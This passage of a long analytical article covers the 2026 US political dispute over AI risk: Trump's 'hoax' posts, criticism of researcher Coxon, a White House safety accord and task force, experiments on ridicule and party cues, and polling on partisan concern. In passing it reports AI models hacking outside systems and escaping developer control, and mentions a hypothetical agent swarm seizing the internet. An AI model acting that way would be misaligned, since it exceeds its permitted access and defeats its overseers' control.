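Trump argued in his posts that a slowdown would waste America's lead over China, and that AI and data centres were the greatest engine of economic development in history. He also wrote that Xi Jinping, China's president, had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, noted that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. A day earlier, China's minister of state security had warned that AI endangered his country's security, though he was worried about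 foreign powers using it rather than machines escaping control.

Trump's most interesting argument was to ask when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Companies sometimes ask for regulation, but usually for rules they expect to survive. In 2009, for example, the cigarette maker Philip Morris supported a law that put tobacco under federal regulation, and its rivals complained that the law would protect its market lead.

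Sacks had made the same kind of complaint about Anthropic for almost a year, and it contradicts what Trump wrote. Rules that help Anthropic against smaller competitors would not bankrupt it. If the rules would bankrupt Anthropic, Amodei is not asking for them to make money, and his request is good evidence that he is sincere. Neither accusation bears on whether Amodei is right about the danger, and Trump's reply about marching robots did not address the botnet Amodei had described.

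### Coxon's ties to effective altruism

Other critics looked into Coxon himself. Two days after he resigned, the conservative site Townhall published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), with a headline describing the story as having become "a Lot More Complicated". On 15 September Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AI with human-level abilities and has little patience with the movement, made a longer case in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He calls Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) who he says went to work for the big labs, then chose his moment to go public with support from effective altruists who know how to work the media.

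Goertzel reports that in 2021, before working on advanced language models, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology". The college has reportedly received money from two of the movement's funds. This connection is loose, since a fellow need not share the views of all the college's donors.

A scholarship is a closer link. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates donors, says Coxon received $20,159 in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The scholarship programme did exist, and it was for people concerned with the long-term future. Goertzel himself calls the exact figure "online gossip", because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

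Coxon told TIME that he admired the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's organisation, and hoped to do similar work explaining to the public what the next few years might bring. It is reasonable to conclude that he had links to effective altruism before he joined the labs and that he now intends to be an advocate.

The claim that the movement helped to publicise his resignation is less certain. Goertzel thinks the timing was "probably" no coincidence. He also points to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, which has long advised young people to take jobs at AI labs and change the labs from within. Someone who cared mainly about money would have waited two months for his shares to vest, but he might have left early either because he wanted a dramatic announcement or because he had had enough. Even if friends helped him write and promote the posts, people often get help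 with important announcements, and that doesn't make them false.

If Goertzel is right about all of it, Coxon was probably worried about AI before he joined the lab, and readers who imagined an ordinary programmer changing his mind after seeing something frightening at work would be mistaken. His resignation would then be poor evidence that working in a lab makes people worried. His earlier views would also make his general criticism of the lab less informative, but they wouldn't discredit any documentary evidence of specific problems he brought out.

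Coxon's posts were closer to opinion than to documentary evidence. The better evidence for what he alleged came from other people. Hubinger confirmed that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That report supports Coxon's charge that OpenAI was not acting responsibly, regardless of the scholarship he received.

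Goertzel says Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and describes him as a capable researcher, with a silver medal from the International Mathematical Olympiad, whom he would otherwise consider hiring. He doesn't accuse Coxon of lying, but he complains that Coxon and the press left out part of the story. That complaint is fair, and an article that introduced Coxon as a former Anthropic researcher with earlier ties to effective altruism would have been more accurate.

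### Johnston's study of the backlash

By mid-September each side suspected the other of running a campaign. Johnston tried to measure the campaign against the advocates in an article for the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September. Using AI tools, he searched X by keyword, collected more than 10,000 posts, and identified dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, or argued that existing liability law could take the place of new regulation.

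Versions of these arguments had long circulated, but Johnston's charts show each rising sharply just after Coxon resigned. Johnston thinks much of the sudden interest in METR came from Amodei's essay, which named it as a possible evaluator.

Johnston found that much of the posting came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the AI industry or the government. They included Leading the Future, a16z, the *All-In* podcast and the White House, as well as Alliance for the Future, an anti-regulation group that does not name its donors, and Innovation Council Action, which had promised $100 million to support Trump's AI agenda. But he also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few critics, including Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed the warnings as industry hype.

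The ties are the most useful part of the study because readers can check them. The founders of a16z are among Leading the Future's main donors, and Sacks co-hosts *All-In* and advises Trump. Johnston gives good reasons to count the same complaint from a venture capital firm, a super PAC and a popular podcast as fewer than three separate opinions.

His evidence that the accounts were acting together is much weaker. He looked for accounts that attacked AI safety advocates, so he was bound to find accounts that did so often. He would need a matching sample from the other side to learn whether the backlash was unusual. A search for posts praising Coxon would presumably find safety organisations, their employees and people who had received grants from the same few donors, all posting in the same week.

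The charts have a related problem, which is that a rise in attacks can look like a campaign even when all posts about AI rose just as much. Suppose accounts posted 100 attacks a day before the resignation and 1,000 a day afterwards. If the number of all posts about AI also rose, from 10,000 a day to 100,000, then attacks made up 1% of them in both periods. A post with more than 100 million views gives everyone who disagrees with it a reason to reply at once, so timing alone can't separate people who planned their replies together from people who were annoyed by the same thing. Private messages or payments could show coordination, and so could identical wording posted within minutes by accounts with no public connection.

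Sacks and his co-hosts had made the same leap two weeks earlier, when they concluded that a burst of warnings was a psyop. Johnston was more careful, because he collected data and named accounts that did not fit his theory.

One of the nine categories, the view that courts should make AI companies pay for the harm they cause and that this would work better than licences, may be wrong, but it is also a serious argument and hardly an attack. Johnston also writes that the effort is working, and cites the White House as an example. But he counts the White House among the accounts behind the campaign, so its posts don't prove that the campaign persuaded anyone.

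Johnston also has an interest in the dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their promises. OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025. His list of accounts and his method for sorting posts deserve the same scrutiny as they would if a16z had published a study of AI safety advocates.

### From a technical dispute to party loyalty

Basu writes that Trump translated a long argument about AI's dangers into the "partisan grammar" of his movement, with its hoaxes, conspiracies and traitors. Trump had also used the word "hoax" for the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia, climate change, the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and complaints about the cost of living. Even a voter who knew nothing about AI could recognise these subjects, and most Americans had taken a side on them long before. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto had similarly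 listed existential risk beside environmental standards for companies, but for readers in technology rather than the whole public.

Trump also accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". After that, a Republican who asked for any other guardrail could seem to be saying that Trump was not enough. The word "traitors" went further, because evidence might correct someone who overestimates the danger of AI, but it is no defence against a charge of treason.

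This changed the position of Republican politicians within days. Cruz was giving an opinion about a technology when he called the risk "scary as hell", but a Republican senator who repeated his words on 15 September would have been contradicting the president. Vice President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

The people asking for caution did not fit Trump's division between his supporters and the Democrats. Musk, one of Trump's biggest donors, supported Amodei's proposal to slow down. Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley wanted stricter rules than Amodei did, and Amodei himself had praised Trump's AI Action Plan the year before.

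Trump's allies had already linked AI risk advocacy to their political opponents. Basu notes that Sacks now counted former Biden officials as part of the "Doomer Industrial Complex", and some of the posts that Johnston collected accused advocates of serving a left-wing or "globalist" agenda. Moskovitz's donations to Democrats gave the charge some basis, but they have no bearing on whether a swarm of AI agents could seize control of the internet.

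### What the government did next

Two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump invited technology executives to the White House to promise that they would be careful. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump compared to a constitution. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards.

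The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", so a company can't be fined for breaking it, though it may be embarrassed. By comparison, California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own published safety plan. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

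Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". Huang, who sat beside Trump, said "safety is how trust is earned". Fifteen days earlier, Huang had held a phone while Trump told an audience that the main safety fear was a hoax.

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a change that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. The existing legal definition of AI applies to the new term for now, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. That definition covers ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations, so the government's term now includes programs that suggest films. AI risk advocates use the term for systems that far surpass people, and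 some want to ban such systems. In the government's vocabulary, their proposal now sounds like a ban on all AI.

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to the statement quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), its job is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology and to protect Americans' interests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and was formerly a managing partner at a16z. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that they are to consult consumers,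 religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies.

Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such a body, which can fine its members. It answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to lead. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed something similar in July. With a strong government supervisor, such a body could do more than the accord does. It could also let the biggest companies write rules that suit them, which is the regulatory capture that Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking.

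The Force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and commissioned a report on the risks of AI. It also told AI labs to report incidents in which their models misbehave, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

These steps are more cautious than Trump's posts. A government that saw nothing to fear would not need a report on the risks or an account of every model that escaped its developer's control. The posts and the policy are partly compatible, because someone can consider human extinction a fantasy and still want to know when an AI system hacks a company. But Trump had called for no guardrail except himself, and two weeks later he praised the use of outside evaluators, which was the first item in the plan of the man he had mocked as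 a "perfect little angel".

Otherwise, policy closely followed the rhetoric. The government set no limit on the speed of AI development and imposed no penalties, and the accord does not give evaluators the employee-like access that Amodei wanted governments to require. It is also unclear how much credit Coxon deserves for the steps the government did take. Basu describes the accord as a response to a series of safety failures at AI companies, which had begun before Coxon resigned. The Force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, a few weeks after the Democrats take control of Congress.

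## What experiments show about ridicule, attacks on motive and party cues

In his "hoax" posts, Trump mocked people who warn about AI, questioned their motives and appealed to party loyalty. Psychologists and political scientists have studied each of these tactics, mostly on topics unrelated to AI.

### What mockery does to the people who watch it

*Is It You or Is It Me?*, a 2000 paper by the Canadian psychologists Janes and Olson, describes two experiments on people who watch somebody else being mocked. In the first, each participant watched one of three eight-minute videos of a stand-up comedian. In one video he made fun of another man, joking, for example, that a lonely hearts club had turned the man away because it wasn't that desperate. In another he told the same jokes about himself, and in the third his jokes had no target.

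Participants then rated some cartoons on a sheet that already showed ratings, supposedly from earlier participants. The psychologists had made these up and had given the funniest cartoons the lowest ratings. People who had watched the comedian mock someone else stuck closer to the false ratings than the other two groups did. In a ring-toss game, more of them than in the other groups stood either so close to the peg that they could hardly miss or so far away that missing would not be embarrassing, which psychologists treat as a sign of fearing failure.

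The second experiment produced the same pattern with a video about changing a bicycle tyre, in which an assistant mocked the instructor's mistakes. When the instructor made the same remarks about himself, viewers conformed no more than those who heard no ridicule.

Janes and Olson call the effect "jeer pressure". They point out that nobody on a recording could have ridiculed the viewers, so the pressure may be stronger at work or at a party, where anyone present could be the next target. But their article gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects. The viewers also lost nothing by going along with a stranger's opinion of a cartoon, whereas a researcher who keeps quiet about a danger gives up something she thinks important.

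If jeer pressure exists in the AI debate, it would discourage a founder whose peers joke about doomers from admitting to a worry about AI risk, and an AI safety researcher whose peers joke about accelerationists from admitting to a doubt. More than 1,100 AI employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing development despite years of mockery, though nobody knows how many more would have signed without it.

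Ridicule may damage its target's reputation less than one would expect. In experiments from 1999 that Janes and Olson summarise, people who heard disparaging jokes about men or lawyers did not think any worse of those groups afterwards. But participants who recited jokes about Newfoundlanders, whom other Canadians sometimes stereotype, later described them more negatively than people who had recited harmless jokes. If this holds for AI, memes about doomers may harden the opinions of the people who post them more than they change anyone else's.

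### Ridicule compared with argument

Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, tested whether mockery can change a belief. They played 813 Hungarians a recording claiming that Jews secretly control the world and that bankers and the European Union exploit Hungary. Participants rated their agreement with eight such claims. Each then heard one of four recordings, chosen at random: a rebuttal with facts and figures, a speech mocking people who believe such claims, an appeal for sympathy with the accused groups, or a weather forecast. Afterwards, they rated their agreement with the eight claims again.

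Among the 709 people who listened to the end, agreement fell by roughly three points on an 80-point scale after either the rebuttal or the mockery, and hardly changed after the other two recordings. The rebuttal group ended up clearly below the weather group. The mockery group was also lower, but a gap that large would appear about 6% of the time even if mockery did nothing, just above the 5% cutoff researchers normally use. The two results were too close to show that rebuttal works better than mockery.

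The researchers left out 104 people who had stopped listening early. If mockery had driven believers away, leaving them out would have made mockery look more effective than it was. But the remaining groups were similar in size, with 178 people in the mockery group and 173 in the weather group, so this probably didn't happen.

The mocking speech also contained arguments. It covered the same logical flaws as the rebuttal, but derided them and associated believers with people who think lizard men exist. The experiment therefore shows that an argument can still work when the speaker is contemptuous. It didn't test jokes without arguments, which make up much of the mockery of AI risk advocates. Garry Tan's comment on SB 1047, "EA just doing EA things", for example, gave no argument against the bill.

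A change of three points in 80 is small, but that is normal in this field. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, found that the most common method, priming, had mostly small effects. In priming, researchers first prompt people to think analytically or to watch for persuasion tricks.

Former believers give a less favourable account of mockery. *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, a study of people who had left conspiracy communities, concludes that laughing at believers doesn't work and may put them on the defensive. These people had held their beliefs for much longer than an experiment lasts. But the study relies on their memories and has no comparison group of believers who weren't mocked.

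### Conflict of interest against bad data

The evidence on attacks on motive is stronger. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave 439 American college students a list of scientific claims, each from a named researcher. The claims were invented or obscure so that the students would not already have opinions about them. One claim was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

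Some claims stood alone and others came with a sentence of criticism. For the foot powder, one version pointed out that the researcher had used no control group, and another that the manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for more than eight years. Participants marked on a six-point scale how far they favoured or opposed the claim itself. Barnes and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 199 American adults from an online panel. The table gives the average loss of support, in points, compared with the same claim on its own:

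| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The researcher faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The researcher had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The researcher's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Other researchers consider him or her sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

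The first four criticisms did about equal damage, and the differences between them were small enough to be chance. The last two had no reliable effect. Contrary to what Barnes and colleagues had expected, a flaw in the study did not matter more than the researcher's finances.

Participants had reason to consider who was paid because, like the homeowner who has only the roofer's word, they couldn't inspect the evidence themselves. But a cancer study without a control group shows very little, whoever paid for it, and a paid consultant can still run a good trial. A careful reader would probably have treated the missing control group as the more serious problem.

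David Sacks's charge that Anthropic spreads fear to win regulation attacks the company's motives, while Yann LeCun's description of Dario Amodei as "completely deluded" is closer to a charge of incompetence. If people react to AI as participants did in the foot powder experiment, Sacks's accusation does more damage, even though LeCun is the scientist. The same reaction would also hurt the critics, since readers who learn that Marc Andreessen invests in AI companies have a similar reason to doubt his reassurances.

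The experiment was simpler than a real dispute because participants read a single accusation, presented as fact, and the researcher never replied. In contrast, Anthropic denies the charge against it, and readers can also learn what Sacks has invested in. Experts may also react differently. Barnes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the quality of a researcher's methods mattered much more than the source of funding, and they suggest that this may be because its participants were scientists.

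### Good deeds in public

Philosophers dispute whether accusations of virtue signalling are fair. Such accusations encourage people to think less of a good deed because others saw it, and many people do this even without hearing an accusation. *Virtue Discounting* (Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2023) reports 14 online experiments with 9,360 participants. The researchers asked participants to imagine a woman who had, for example, given blood and volunteered at an animal shelter, and told some that she did these things in private and others that she did them in public. Participants rated her as less virtuous when she acted in public, largely because they thought she was acting less on principle.

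In some experiments, the researchers told participants that she was especially generous when it would improve her reputation, so the low ratings there are not surprising. In other versions, they told participants only that people knew what she had done, which is a fairer test of how suspicious we are.

The discount was smaller for fair acts, such as cutting up food and letting the other person choose a piece, than for generous ones. The researchers had predicted this. They reasoned that someone who acts fairly may just be following a rule everyone is expected to follow, so observers have less reason to suspect her of showing off.

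People who warn about AI can't avoid the discount by keeping their warnings private, because hardly anyone would hear them. Some readers of Jacob Coxon's resignation posts probably admired him less than if they had heard about his resignation from a friend. But Kraft-Todd and colleagues also note that a friend who gives to charity under her own name is likely to influence us more than an anonymous donor, even though we credit the anonymous donor with more virtue. Their participants were also rating a woman's character, and she made no claim for them to believe or disbelieve.

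### Following the party

The best-known experiment on party cues is in Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003). Cohen asked liberal and conservative American students what they thought of a welfare programme, which was generous in one version and strict in another. When he didn't mention the parties, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When he told them where the parties supposedly stood, most followed their own party, even if that meant liberals supporting strict benefits or conservatives supporting generous ones. The students still thought they had judged the programme on its contents.

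People may rely on their party's position mainly when they have little other information. In two experiments John Bullock published in 2011, participants received a fair amount of detail about a policy, and that detail affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did.

Cohen invented his parties' positions, so his students might have behaved differently as voters. Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard (2021) studied how voters reacted to a real change in their own party's position. They surveyed the same Danes five times around the time a party suddenly reversed its stance on two major welfare issues. The party's supporters quickly moved towards the new position, even if they had previously held the opposite view. The study did not randomly assign voters to parties, and other news may have contributed to the shift.

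The evidence on AI is less direct. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports a survey of Germans and Americans about four ways of moderating AI output, including making it safer and less biased. Supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to favour all four. The researchers consider this consistent with party cues, since politicians in those parties say similar things. But voters who already wanted limits on technology may have chosen those parties for related reasons. On average, women also favoured moderation more than men did, a difference that party cues are unlikely to explain.

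### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other experiments have tested warnings about AI. In 2023 Timnit Gebru and her colleagues complained that the pause letter drew attention away from harms already under way. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, also objected to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

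This is good evidence that worrying about one risk doesn't make a person worry less about the other, at least just after reading a headline. The two may still compete for limited time or money. A Senate committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the month to runaway systems can't use it to discuss biased hiring software, even if every senator cares about both. Hoes and Gilardi measured people's concerns, not how legislators, editors or donors divide their time and money.

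### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, who wants AI development stopped, had about an hour with an audience at Harvard, far longer than the few seconds it takes to read a headline. He spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university and raised counterarguments. One was that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have, because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

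*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares anonymous surveys taken at the start and end of an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom could be matched across the two. They were asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven broad ranges, so the median's rise from 50% to 70% was a move of only one range. Six in ten people gave the same answer both times.

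The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, though ten people are too few to show much.

These results fit the idea that people start to worry once they learn the arguments, which may also explain why the AI experts least familiar with those arguments were the least concerned. But newcomers may tend to agree with whoever is on stage. Kestin put objections to Soares, but no opponent argued the other side, and there was no comparison group. Some people may also have felt they ought to report more concern after hearing about extinction for an hour, and the audience had chosen to attend. Soares and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits in their paper. A better test would randomly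 assign people to hear Soares, LeCun or a debate between them, and ask about their concern again a month later.

### How far the findings apply to the AI debate

In these experiments, the researchers did not call anyone a "doomer" or tell participants that a company would profit from the safety rule it was recommending. Researchers could easily test the effect of the second accusation by showing all participants the same rule and telling only half of them that Anthropic had drafted it.

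Until someone does, the foot-powder experiment is probably the best guide. Most people can't check a forecast about superintelligence, just as they couldn't check the claim about cancer, so they have to decide whom to trust, and the accusation that somebody is making money is easy to understand. That accusation should do less damage to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google before he spoke out, than to Amodei. It should also do less damage to a warning that comes with evidence an ordinary reader can follow, such as the hacking of Hugging Face, though Barnes and colleagues didn't test that.

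The Danish study gives reason to expect that some Republicans followed Trump when he called fear of AI a hoax. AI may differ from welfare, however, because prominent Republicans disagreed about it in public, so a voter who admired both Trump and Josh Hawley got opposite cues. Opinion polls can show whether the parties' supporters moved apart, but polls alone can't establish that Trump's posts were the cause.

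The Hungarian experiment is the hardest to apply to the AI debate. Its participants heard mockery of the belief that Jews secretly rule the world, which has no serious expert support. Many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, so a speaker who compares advocates with believers in lizard men also has to give listeners a reason to discount those researchers. The experiment is equally weak grounds for assuming that mocking LeCun or Andreessen would change the minds of people who agree with them.

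Apart from the Danish study, these experiments measured reactions within minutes or, at Harvard, about an hour, but the public has been hearing about doomers and regulatory capture since 2023. A charge that lowers ratings of a stranger's claim by 0.8 points on first hearing might lower them further after many repetitions, or people might stop noticing the charge. They might also have heard the reply by then.

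## What polls show about public opinion and party division

AI risk is not yet a partisan issue in the United States the way immigration is. Large majorities in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, and neither party has a clear advantage on the subject. But liberals now worry about AI much more than conservatives do, which was not true in 2023. The polls are good evidence of this gap, but much weaker evidence that attacks on AI risk advocates caused it.

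### The polls of autumn 2026

In polls taken in the weeks after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and Trump called fear of AI a hoax, the gap between the parties depended heavily on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes an AP-NORC poll that found a similar gap on the speed of AI development. But in *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of likely voters, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation.

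Another poll, by Politico, asked about the worst case. Goddard (2026) summarises it in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers similar ground. The New York Times and Siena asked which party voters trusted on AI, according to Rothschild (2026) in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. In *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), the progressive polling project Navigator Research asked whether people had a favourable view of AI. The table shortens the questions.

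| Poll | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, published 15 September | Voters | Which party do you trust more on AI? | Republicans 42%, Democrats 40% |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 1,007 likely voters | What should come first in AI? | Safety 76% (80% of Democrats, 73% of Republicans) |
| Politico, published 16 September | Americans | Is there a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity? | Yes 63% |
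| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September | A sample that included 1,401 registered voters | How serious are the risks of AI? | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64% (76% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans) |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Adults | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very or somewhat concerned 73% |
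| Navigator, 1–5 October | Americans | Is your view of AI favourable? | Favourable 46%, unfavourable 45% (Republicans 54% and 39%) |

The results sheet for *Trump and AI* doesn't name a sponsor. Its layout matches results published by the AI Policy Institute (2026), which favours regulation, and by the progressive group Demand Progress (*National AI Toplines*, 2025), though all three may simply have used the same polling firm. The survey deserves somewhat less weight than AP-NORC's because readers can't tell who chose the questions.

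Politico's 63% may include people who think disaster is very unlikely, since someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably call it a real possibility. When The Argument asked 3,008 voters in May and June how likely AI was to cause human extinction, only about a quarter said it was likely.

YouGov's 24-point gap may also overstate the parties' disagreement, because it counts only the strongest answer. If another 30% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans called the risks somewhat serious, 83% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans would see a serious risk, a gap of four points. The parties would differ mainly in how strongly they worried.

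### Moving apart, or worrying at different speeds

A pollster has to ask the same question at least twice to show that a gap has grown, so a large gap in September doesn't show this on its own. Even then, the gap alone doesn't show how opinion changed within each party. Suppose half of each party worries about AI at first. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans worry a few years later, the gap is 20 points and fewer Republicans worry than before. If 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans worry, the gap is also 20 points, but more Republicans worry than before. A senator who looked only at the gap might conclude in both cases that Republican voters had rejected the warnings, even though most of them had accepted the warnings in the second case.

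Two organisations have published repeated questions that separate these possibilities:

| Question | Earlier result | Later result | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that AI will end humanity? (YouGov) | 2023: 42% of liberals, 45% of conservatives | September 2026: 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | From 3 points, with conservatives more worried, to 17 points, with liberals more worried |
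| Has the government done too little to regulate AI? (Annenberg) | February–March 2026: 77% of Democrats, 53% of Republicans | June–July 2026: 80% of Democrats, 58% of Republicans | From 24 points to 22 |
| Do you oppose new data centres in your area? (Annenberg) | February–March 2026: 57% of Democrats, 39% of Republicans | June–July 2026: 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans | From 18 points to 15 |

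The first row comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* and fits neither of the invented examples. Liberals became much more worried while conservatives barely changed, so liberals account for 19 of the 20 points by which the gap shifted. This comparison probably overstates the difference between the parties, since it leaves out moderates, who belong to both.

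The other two rows come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which surveyed about 1,300 adults twice in 2026. More than nine in ten people in the second survey had also answered the first, so the changes can't be due to a different set of Republicans. The parties moved in the same direction on both questions, with Republicans moving slightly faster. The overall rise in support for regulation was small enough to be chance, but the rise in opposition to data centres was not. People can, however, object to a data centre for reasons unrelated to AI risk.

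Other polls help to date the change. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but by June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt this way, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that people's politics had no significant effect on their overall concern about AI. By March 2026, YouGov was reporting that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

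These questions differ too much for their results to be plotted on one graph, but together the results suggest that the parties were about equally worried about AI in 2025 and that Democrats were more worried by 2026.

A Demand Progress poll in November 2025 found the parties much less divided over regulating AI than over regulating business in general. It asked 2,257 likely voters which of two worries about regulation was greater, first for AI and then for business in general. The parties' answers differed by nine and four points on the two options for AI, and by 34 and 40 points for business in general. Voters evidently weren't just applying their usual views of government to AI.

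The wider gap Annenberg found a few months later may partly reflect its question wording. Annenberg asked, during Trump's presidency, whether the government had done too little. Democrats who said yes may have been criticising the president as well as asking for AI rules.

### What happened after the "hoax" posts

Navigator's polling provides the best evidence of a change among Republicans after Trump's posts. In December 2025, 55% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 38% unfavourably, for a net rating of +17. The rating fell to −1 in September 2026 and was back at +15 by early October.

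Among all Americans, the net rating rose by 10 points between September and October. Among Republicans it rose by 16, so if they made up about 45% of the sample, everyone else's rating rose by only about five. One would expect this difference if Republicans had followed their president.

But there are other explanations. AI companies had signed the White House accord two days before Navigator's October interviews began, and this may have reassured people. The alarm may also have faded with time. Chance could account for part of the change too. If Navigator interviewed 400 Republicans each time, sampling error alone could raise the share who liked AI by almost seven points, and the share rose by seven. People can also like AI and still think it dangerous, as many AI researchers do.

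### Where the parties agree

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Democrats and Republicans also gave similar answers about promoting innovation, which about half of adults considered highly important.

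Support for safety rules is just as broad. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found in June that majorities of both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch is easy to support when the question mentions no drawbacks. Quinnipiac mentioned one when it asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% still supported them, with 9% opposed.

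In Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, said Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome". That month, Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that nearly eight in ten registered voters considered federal action on AI regulation urgent.

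### Where they split

The parties disagree more about whether AI is moving too fast, though a majority of Republicans told AP-NORC that it was. Some of this gap predates the events of September, since an earlier Fox News poll also found Democrats more likely than Republicans to say AI use was moving too quickly.

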